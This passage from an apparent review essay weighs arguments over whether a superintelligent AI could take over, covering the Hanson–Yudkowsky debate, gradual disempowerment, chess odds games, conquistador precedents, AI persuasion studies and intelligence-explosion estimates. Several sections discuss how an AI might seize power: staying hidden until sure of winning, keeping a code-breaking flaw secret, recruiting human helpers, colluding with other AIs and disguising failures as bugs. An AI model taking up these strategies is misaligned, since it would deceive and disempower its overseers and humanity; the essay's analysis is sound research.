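Culture also explains why people with modern brains went so long without being especially powerful. Their power grew greatly only within the last few thousand years, far too quickly for brains to have changed much.

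A singularist can point out that chimpanzees don't build up this kind of culture even when humans raise them, so the right brain has to come first. The better reply is that AI starts with the culture. Developers train models on a large share of everything people have written, and copies of a model can pass on discoveries almost perfectly. A population of copies could be as inventive as the Geniuses and better connected than the Butterflies. It would lack unwritten knowledge, which is considerable in places like chip factories, and would still have to test its ideas.

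Henrich's thesis therefore weakens the analogy with lions and gorillas, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. It suggests that a large, well-connected population of AIs is more worrying than a single brilliant one.

### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

Robin Hanson, the economist whose model of space colonisation Bostrom used, also expects many winners. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky over several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself in isolation until it could overpower everybody else. Hanson thought that would be unlike anything in economic history.

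Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools are so good at making better tools that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Few investors would believe it, because every company depends on thousands of tools that others make, and improving a few of them speeds up only part of the work. His real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build still better ones. The team produced the computer mouse and early versions of several other tools that office workers now use every day, but it didn't take over the economy.

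Hanson expected rapid change. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. Growth became about 280 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But he expected a large part of the world economy to speed up together. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal, but other countries then copied the technology and caught up.

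He also thought that a mind's abilities come mostly from a vast stock of knowledge and less from clever design. If so, an AI project that traded its results with others would learn faster than a secretive one.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the mouse didn't improve the brains of the people designing the next mouse, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence that does the designing. He added that evolution turned an ape's brain into a human one with fairly modest changes and no trade, which suggests that design can matter a great deal. The historical record supports Hanson better, though Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason it might not apply to AI.

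### Services and teams

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether there would be a single AI to win or lose a struggle for power. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each of which would do a limited task with limited resources, deliver the result and stop. One service might translate documents, another design a bridge, and a third check the design for faults. Other services would develop new ones.

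Advances in AI could therefore speed up AI research dramatically without any machine improving itself. The result would resemble Good's intelligence explosion, spread over a whole industry, with people still choosing what to ask for. Drexler also thought people could use some systems to check others, because developers can make collusion harder by building the systems differently, giving them opposing tasks and keeping them from sharing memories.

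One reply is that customers want agents. In the text of a 2025 talk, the scientist Michael Nielsen lists personal assistants, military robots and trading systems among the products that work "better" when they can act on their own. Developers have also largely ignored Drexler's division of labour. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe an industry that builds, tests and advertises single general-purpose models. Drexler's picture has been somewhat more accurate about how companies run these models. They run a general model as many separate copies, and most copies work on one user's task and then stop.

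The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo think the industry is making a mistake, and they expect the deepest discoveries to come from diverse teams of AI agents. Their case rests partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, where someone with a different method can make further progress. The theorem assumes that whenever one member of the pool gets stuck short of the best answer, another can improve on it.

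They also argue that diversity keeps unpopular ideas alive. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, after an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept looking at bacteria anyway, and they turned out to be right.

None of this shows who would hold power. One company could own the whole team, and one very capable AI might use many different methods itself. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could also include many independent minds. A team of AIs prevents a single agent from ruling only if its members want different things and can stop one another from getting them.

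### Losing control without a contest

A world of many AIs might still go badly for people. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen, neither of which requires an AI with a brilliant plan.

In the first account, which Christiano called ending with a whimper, institutions use AI to pursue what they can measure instead of what people want. Companies can train AI towards anything they can score, and it is easier to score reported crimes than actual safety, or a customer's satisfaction than the customer's real interests. As AI gets better, institutions pursue the easy measures more effectively. People notice that something is wrong and introduce better measures, but the systems learn to satisfy those too. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with the trained optimisation, and society loses the ability to change course.

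The second way ends suddenly. Training tries out huge numbers of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence has a reason to score well, so training might produce such systems without anyone intending it. They would do useful work as long as that was the best way to gain influence. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause some of them to fail, which would give the others less reason to keep behaving well. People might not be able to recover from so many failures at once. This resembles Bostrom's covert preparation, except that the AIs don't need a common plan or a leader.

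*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose power even if no AI seeks it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a business needs workers and customers. If AI can do most of this more cheaply, institutions lose a practical reason to care what people want. Anyone who keeps humans in charge for sentimental reasons falls behind competitors who hand control to AI.

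The process can also spread from one area to another. A state funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, so it may pass laws that favour more automation. AI-generated culture could make people more comfortable with the change. All this can happen without anyone being outwitted, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) makes a related distinction between "decisive" risks, where a sudden event destroys or disempowers humanity, and "accumulative" ones, where smaller harms build up. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario of accumulative risk, which combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, a loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Each makes society less able to cope with the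 others, until a shock that it might once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. This outcome differs from Kulveit's, since a society can collapse without any human or machine gaining control of it.

Singularists reply that having many AIs might not protect us, because AIs far more capable than people might find it easier to make agreements with one another than to include us. Good's two machines, which decided by satellite to connect themselves, are an early example. Singularists also reply that one AI might become able to seize power before a slow loss of control was complete. It would then matter little that people had been on course to give power away over the next thirty years.

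### Resistance

Jedlička accepts that gradual accounts are more realistic than sudden ones in that they take economics, culture and politics seriously, but he objects that the people in them hardly do anything. He argues that in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without any meaningful opposition.

Workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees similar resistance to AI starting, including hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Some of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. He imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods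 depend on the industry, and a movement of people it has displaced.

He also thinks a uniform global slide is unlikely, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Big disruptions might come before any superintelligence, because people act on what they expect. For example, a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people cause by anticipating the technological singularity.

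Jedlička is right that the gradual accounts need to explain why people wouldn't fight back. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain this by arguing that a state with AI-run security forces could put down a revolt without soldiers who might change sides. Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance works. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and factory owners kept their machines. Resistance might slow a loss of control, or it might lead a government to rely on AI even more.

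### Nielsen's argument about power

Singularists and their rivals disagree mostly about who, or what, will end up in control. Nielsen thinks this is the wrong focus. In his view, superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it confers, whether people or machines hold that power.

Nielsen builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but a superintelligence that speeds up science would also speed up the discovery of any that exist, and put them within reach of people who could never have found them alone. Some people would want them, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police found that the cult had enough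 sarin to kill more than four million people.

Nielsen argues that training one AI model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much if others can build a model that complies. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal that armies, scientists and idealists all have reasons to pursue. Safe behaviour, by contrast, depends on social agreement about what counts as safe, and is fairly easy to remove from a model once somebody has the weights. He also argues that work on aligning AI may do harm overall, because it makes superintelligence easier to sell and so brings it closer.

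One reader of the essay disputed that last step, suggesting that developers could align a superintelligence not to develop technologies that human institutions can't handle. The reader also pointed out that AIs in charge of robots and infrastructure could destroy humanity without any new technology, by cutting off what people need. Nielsen doesn't deny that an AI could go rogue. He thinks that people who find this implausible then dismiss the whole danger, when they have rejected only one version of it.

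His argument keeps the singularist claim that intelligence brings power but drops the claim that one agent will end up with it. It also gives a reason to want a singleton. If one small group could destroy the world, somebody has to be able to stop every small group, and Bostrom thought this might take effective global governance and very intrusive policing.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that powerful AI is hard to keep from spreading, since it doesn't depend on a scarce material like enriched uranium and determined rivals can match the leaders within months. They therefore consider restrictions brittle and want governments to invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences across society. Nielsen agrees that this is how societies have normally survived new technology. He doubts it will keep working if dangerous abilities arrive faster than institutions can respond, since a single "recipe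 for ruin" would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The three views side by side

The last two columns are simplified, because supporters of those views disagree among themselves. Hanson and Drexler, for instance, are much more hopeful about a world of many AIs than Christiano or Kulveit are.

| | Singularism | Power needs more than intelligence | Control passes to many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
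| What decides power | Intelligence, which can obtain everything else | Authority, institutions, accumulated knowledge and access to the physical world | Competition and trade between many AIs, and how much institutions still depend on people |
| Who ends up holding it | One AI | The people and organisations that use AI | Many AIs, or the companies and states that rely on them |
| How fast | Days to a few years after AI takes over AI research | Decades | Usually years to decades, possibly with a sudden collapse at the end; much faster in Hanson's version |
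| What would prevent disaster | Not building the machine, or getting its goals right before it is too strong to correct | Auditing, monitoring and limits on access, with resilient defences across society | AIs that check one another, institutions that still need people, and organised resistance |

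## How far intelligence can make up for fewer resources

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that intelligence is useful and that a brilliant mind with no money, machines or allies could not do whatever it liked. They disagree about how much smarter one side must be to overcome an opponent with most of the soldiers, computers and money. The takeover argument's premise that intelligence can produce the other things that bring power assumes that intelligence can make up for a large shortage of resources. Nobody knows how much smarter a side would have to be in the world as a whole, but chess players have measured how much skill makes up for missing pieces.

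### Chess with missing pieces

A strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting the game without a piece. To say how much skill a missing piece is worth, players need a scale for skill, and chess has one in the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a master is at about 2200 and the best player in the world at about 2850. Ratings only have a meaning within the group of players who earned them. As *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out, an 1800 among chess programs isn't the same as an 1800 among people.

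The blogger titotal, a sceptic of AI takeover, reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* playing the chess program Stockfish 14 without its queen as an experiment. Stockfish has an estimated rating of 3549 and titotal's was around 1100, so the rating formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding bad mistakes and swapping pieces whenever possible. Swapping pieces increased titotal's relative lead. By the usual piece values, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, it was 27 against 18, a lead of 50 per cent.

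The blogger did worse when Stockfish had a smaller handicap. The blogger won about half the games in which Stockfish gave up two bishops. When Stockfish gave up only a rook, the blogger needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. This was because a rook does little in its corner early in the game, and by the time the blogger's extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material it had given up.

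The blogger was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, and saw no point in discussing how the game would go because the amateur can't expect to win. The blogger replied that an amateur with an extra queen does win, and concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome.

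That is surely right, but the experiment understates how large a disadvantage intelligence can overcome, because Stockfish is badly suited to playing from a losing position. It picks its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly. Against perfect replies, a player without a queen loses whatever move it makes, so Stockfish does little to favor the moves most likely to confuse a human.

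Since 2024, volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network chess program, specifically for odds games. The grandmaster Kaufman runs them on his home computers and describes their training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games a piece down against networks that imitate human players, and a new network learns from the results. *Search-contempt* (2025) added a second improvement by changing how the program looks ahead, so that it keeps assuming its opponent will make mistakes however long it searches.

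The new search made a large difference. In a test at queen odds against a fixed opponent, Leela with its old search won 23 per cent of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 per cent with 800, but only 25 per cent with 20,000. With the new search, it won 37, 58 and 82 per cent. The old version got worse between 800 and 20,000 positions because the further it searched, the more thoroughly it found replies that defeated its own traps.

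Leela's results against strong humans depend on the handicap and on how long the human has to think. Leela usually takes a second or two per move at every time control.

| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 88% |
| A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman | 83% |
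| A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | Just under half |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 68% |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | 75% |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, with an average rating of 2166 | 71% |
| A queen | Bullet chess, with a minute or so for the whole game | Nakamura | 50% |

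Nakamura was then among the top few players in the world. After the match at rook odds, Kaufman (2025) wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. Lenderman's games come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Benjamin had helped IBM prepare the computer Deep Blue for its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. He was the only one of these players to win a match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum.

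Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of fast and slow games. In fast games at rook odds, Leela scored 44.5 points out of 59, or about 75 per cent, against top-50 grandmasters. By the Elo formula, that score puts a player 195 points above the opposition. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, so Leela performed like a player rated 2909 despite starting without a rook. In Jerusalem, where people had 90 minutes and cash prizes for wins and draws, it performed at 2321. The extra time helped the human side by almost 600 points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent expects about 3 per cent of the points, compared with 50 per cent against an equal.

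Time to think is therefore a resource too, and with enough of it a weaker player can hold on to a material lead. The five people who won in Jerusalem found ways to simplify the game, but they also had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some people lost with 92. The same article estimates that in slow games, a player with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela, and a player with an extra knight needs about 2600.

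Even heavier handicaps don't guarantee the human a win in fast games. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat a version of Leela that gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player plus a second a move. Only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman was sure that Leela's results would get noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

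The programs also improved quickly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara beat the first knight-odds version by 7 to 3 in March 2024. That December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost to its successor by 9.5 to 4.5. An estimate of how much material a superhuman player can give away is therefore likely to be too low if it is based on one year's program.

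Casual online games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or pick a harder setting, while people who lose keep trying. It also suggests that people copy the program's fast pace even when they have plenty of time. Prize matches avoid some of these problems.

The value of an extra piece also depends on how skilled the player is. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a good club player, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. If the same holds outside chess, a count of humanity's tanks and data centres is of little use without an estimate of how competently people would use them.

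### What a closed game leaves out

In chess, the rules are fixed, players can't invent new pieces, and pieces can't change sides. Titotal lists several features of the real world that would help the smarter side, including secret information, new technology and betrayal. But the blogger also argues that the imbalance in resources could be much larger than a missing rook. An AI that people caught early might face all the world's armed forces while still needing humans to supply its electricity.

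There is some evidence that hidden information alone doesn't protect people from a superhuman player. In "Fog of War" chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a program, Obscuro, that beat the world's top player of this variant by 16 games to 4. The program knew every rule and every possible move, but nobody has that knowledge in politics.

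A bigger difference is how much practice the Leela bots had. They had played over a million games online by December 2025, on top of the hundreds of thousands used in training, and the volunteers kept whatever worked. An AI trying to take over the world would have to do well on something close to its first attempt. It might rehearse against simulated people, as Leela does, but a simulated government would be much less accurate than a simulated chess player.

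The rules of these matches also barred the humans from using computer help. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, as do Narayanan and Kapoor elsewhere, that the fair comparison is with people who have their own AI tools. In chess, an amateur with an extra rook who copied Stockfish's moves would beat Leela nearly every time. Outside chess, such tools help only if people can trust them.

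Finally, both chess players know they are playing. Readers of titotal's post objected that a sensible AI would stay hidden until it could be sure of winning, so people would never get to use their greater resources. This objection is reasonable, but the AI could fail to stay hidden, and it would have to hide when it had the fewest resources.

### Three conquerors

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three historical conquests to argue against the view that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1507 and 1515 with a few ships and seldom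 more than a couple of thousand men. Those ports gave Portugal control of a large share of Indian Ocean trade.

These men had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled among themselves. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not by centuries. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a huge territory quickly, and that a takeover by an AI that starts small is more plausible than it sounds.

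Historians usually give the Spaniards less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that disease and divisions among native peoples mattered more than any Spanish genius, and that steel weapons were a further advantage. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler several years before Pizarro arrived, and the ruler's sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

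By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final siege, so Spaniards made up around 1 per cent of the army. His most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to want them defeated.

In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had been reading history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Albuquerque is his best evidence against the view that disease explains the conquistadors' success, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Albuquerque took only ports, which he could do because Portuguese ships carried better guns, and the great inland states of India and Persia survived.

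Cortés's dependence on allies is also evidence for both sides. He didn't overpower a stronger enemy with 500 men, but he didn't need to, because he worked out who hated whom in a divided region and ended up in charge of a coalition that could have crushed him at any time. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too. An AI that set out to win by intelligence would presumably look for similar divisions, and there are plenty of rival states and companies.

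Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is a flawed test of intelligence, because he wasn't cleverer than the emperor Moctezuma in the way that a superintelligence would be cleverer than people. He had steel, horses, ships, and the experience of earlier conquests in the Caribbean, and reinforcements kept arriving from Spain's colonies. The example shows the value of better technology and a method the Spanish had already used, against people who had never met either. It supports the first claim of singularism only if intelligence can supply those things.

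The three famous cases also prove only that a small force can win, not how often it does, because people remember the conquerors who won. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

### Changing people's minds

An AI without a body would need human allies even more than Cortés did, at least at first. Since 2025, several large randomised experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people.

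In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political leanings. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that its opponent ended up agreeing with it more were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent faced a human without them, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 64 per cent. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant. The human debaters were ordinary participants, and a trained negotiator might have done better.

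*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion on a much larger scale, with 76,977 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. In the most persuasive set-up, a chat of a few minutes moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers followed up with some of the participants a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

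The researchers' other finding supports singularism less. Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The researchers checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. If persuasion depended mostly on intelligence, model size should have mattered more. Within the range of models they tested, a well-tuned model of modest ability could compete with a more intelligent one, and people could tune models for their own side.

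Firmly held opinions are harder to shift. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment on 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters towards her by about 4 points out of 100. The shifts were around 10 points in Canada and Poland, where people had probably heard less about the candidates.

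Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Their participants took a quiz and earned money for right answers while a persuader tried to influence them. When persuaders argued for wrong answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while humans working for a bonus lowered it by about 8. The result seems to weaken the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the stakes were small and the human persuaders had no special training.

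None of these participants gave up anything they valued much. Changing an opinion about housing policy by 16 points is very different from getting an engineer to copy a company's secret files. The average effect may also be the wrong thing to measure, because an AI looking for helpers doesn't have to convince the typical person. If one person in a thousand would do what it asked, it would find a thousand helpers by talking to a million people, provided that none of the other 999,000 reported it.

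### What thinking can do alone, and what it has to wait for

Some knowledge gives power to whoever finds it and can be found by thought alone. For example, the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages rely on mathematical problems that are widely believed to be hard. Someone who discovered an easy way to solve one of these problems could break the codes that depend on it without needing a factory or an army.

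If an AI found such a weakness, it might be able to read other people's messages or impersonate them, depending on the weakness, and so gain access to money and machines. That would be strong evidence for the premise that intelligence can produce other resources, since human experts have had strong incentives to find such flaws and have looked for decades.

The side with more resources could respond by switching to codes that rest on different mathematical problems, though replacing the old ones everywhere would take years. An AI that discovered a flaw would be in a much stronger position if it kept the discovery to itself, because owners who learned of it could warn the defenders.

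Achieving most goals takes more than having an idea. Software is a good test of how much the remaining work slows AI down, because programming is among the things AI does best and programs need no raw materials. Writing code is only part of the work of releasing a program, so faster coding speeds up releases by a smaller amount.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose that a release takes a fixed amount of work, that a share *s* of it is coding, and that AI makes coding three times as fast and leaves everything else alone. The rate of releases then goes up by a factor of

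1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/3)

which is about 1.36 when *s* is 40 per cent. With that share, even an AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 67 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to ship it.

Singularists can answer that a smarter AI would do those jobs as well. That is plausible for some of them, in which case the limit comes from how work is divided today, not from AI. But faster programming doesn't give people more hours in the day to use the new programs. An AI seeking power would face both kinds of delay. It could remove the first by becoming more capable, but it would have to wait out the second or find a way around it.

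### The limits of foresight

Planning also runs into a limit that better reasoning can't remove. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. If a forecast begins with an error *e* that doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days the error is *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A forecast is useful until its error reaches some level *L*, which happens after

*d* × log₂(*L*/*e*) days

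If errors double every *d* days, dividing the starting error by ten adds *d* × log₂10, or about 3.3*d*, days to a forecast's useful range. With a doubling time of two days, tenfold better data adds 6.6 days and millionfold better data adds 40. The gains may be smaller in the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones, so no improvement in the data could extend the useful range past a certain limit.

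Within these limits, better data, computers and methods have lengthened useful weather forecasts by roughly a day per decade. In the simple formula, with errors that double every two days, cutting the starting error by 29 per cent extends a forecast by only one day, though that day is very useful to a city that has to evacuate before a hurricane.

Barak and Edelman think politics and business are chaotic. Many people interact, each of them hard to predict, and beyond some point in the future a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. They expect AI to be far better than people at tasks that people can judge on completion, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, but to have much less of an advantage in strategies that take years to pay off, such as those a chief executive sets.

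They support this with data on Swedish men, who took an intelligence test when they entered the army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, yet the company heads earned three times as much. So the people who set long-term strategy aren't the ones with the highest scores. But the heads of large companies had scored higher than the heads of small ones, which points the other way. All of these men were also close together on the scale that matters to singularists, which runs from mice to people and beyond.

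A more serious difficulty is that an agent doesn't have to foresee the whole path to its goal. It can act, see what happens and adjust. Sensitivity to small changes can even help an agent that knows which changes to make. In the 1980s, NASA engineers sent ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, to meet a comet by making small course changes where the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun would magnify them.

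A long plan is much more likely to work if the planner can adjust when a step fails. Suppose that a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working. If one failure ruins the plan, the chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the planner gets a second try at any step that fails, each step works 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan 82 per cent. A plan for taking over the world would have to survive many surprises, so second tries would matter more than long-range prediction. An AI would get second tries only as long as its failures looked like ordinary bugs or went unnoticed.

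## Whether a lead would grow into world control

Singularism's second claim, that power would end up with a single agent, is true only if a small lead would grow into a very large one. Whether it would depends on how much harder AI gets to improve as it gets better. Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff didn't specify this. Economists have a method for measuring it in other fields, which researchers have recently applied to AI.

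### Returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times a technology's output doubles when the cumulative effort behind it doubles. For AI software, output is roughly how much useful thinking a fixed set of computers can do. If *r* is 2, doubling the cumulative effort quadruples output, while if *r* is 0.5, it raises output by only 41 per cent.

Whether *r* exceeds 1 matters only once AI does the research. Better software then also means more researchers, because the same computers can run more copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the effect with a toy model in which one AI writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs.

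Suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second takes six papers, which two AIs write in 3 months, and the third takes 18, which four AIs write in 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point progress becomes infinite in the model.

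In general, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for the software to double, and each time there are twice as many researchers to do the work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1, this equals 1 and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer.

In an example from Forethought, the software's first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an *r* of 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Even in the slower case, the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, so an *r* below 1 rules out runaway growth but still allows a year of very fast progress.

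### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Forethought collected these central estimates, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
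| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |

Some of these estimates are simple calculations. The last figure, 4, is the typical algorithm's improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by the growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. The estimate for chess is below 1, and it rests on unusually good data because progress in chess software has been measured frequently. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes such frequent measurements of software research as the exception.

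Forethought then raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, because they leave out entirely new abilities and the improvements developers make after training. It cut that range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical improvements came while computing power was growing fast, and a software explosion would have to run on existing hardware. Both adjustments are guesses, and either is big enough to move *r* across the threshold.

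A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It expected automation to make software progress about eight times as fast at first, and gave about a 60 per cent chance that progress would keep accelerating after that. A reader on LessWrong worried that people would mistake the paper's formal presentation for evidence, which is a reasonable concern given that the median is so close to 1.

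In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

The averages behind that result imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6. This estimate is high, since Chan and colleagues also expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

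Ho and Whitfill (2025) give these estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but are far from confident in them. Only one of the three 90 per cent intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields.

### Thorstad's objections

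In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI might come close to human intelligence, but denies that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He thinks this idea rests on growth assumptions that nobody has justified. Fast growth often flattens out. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth has since slowed.

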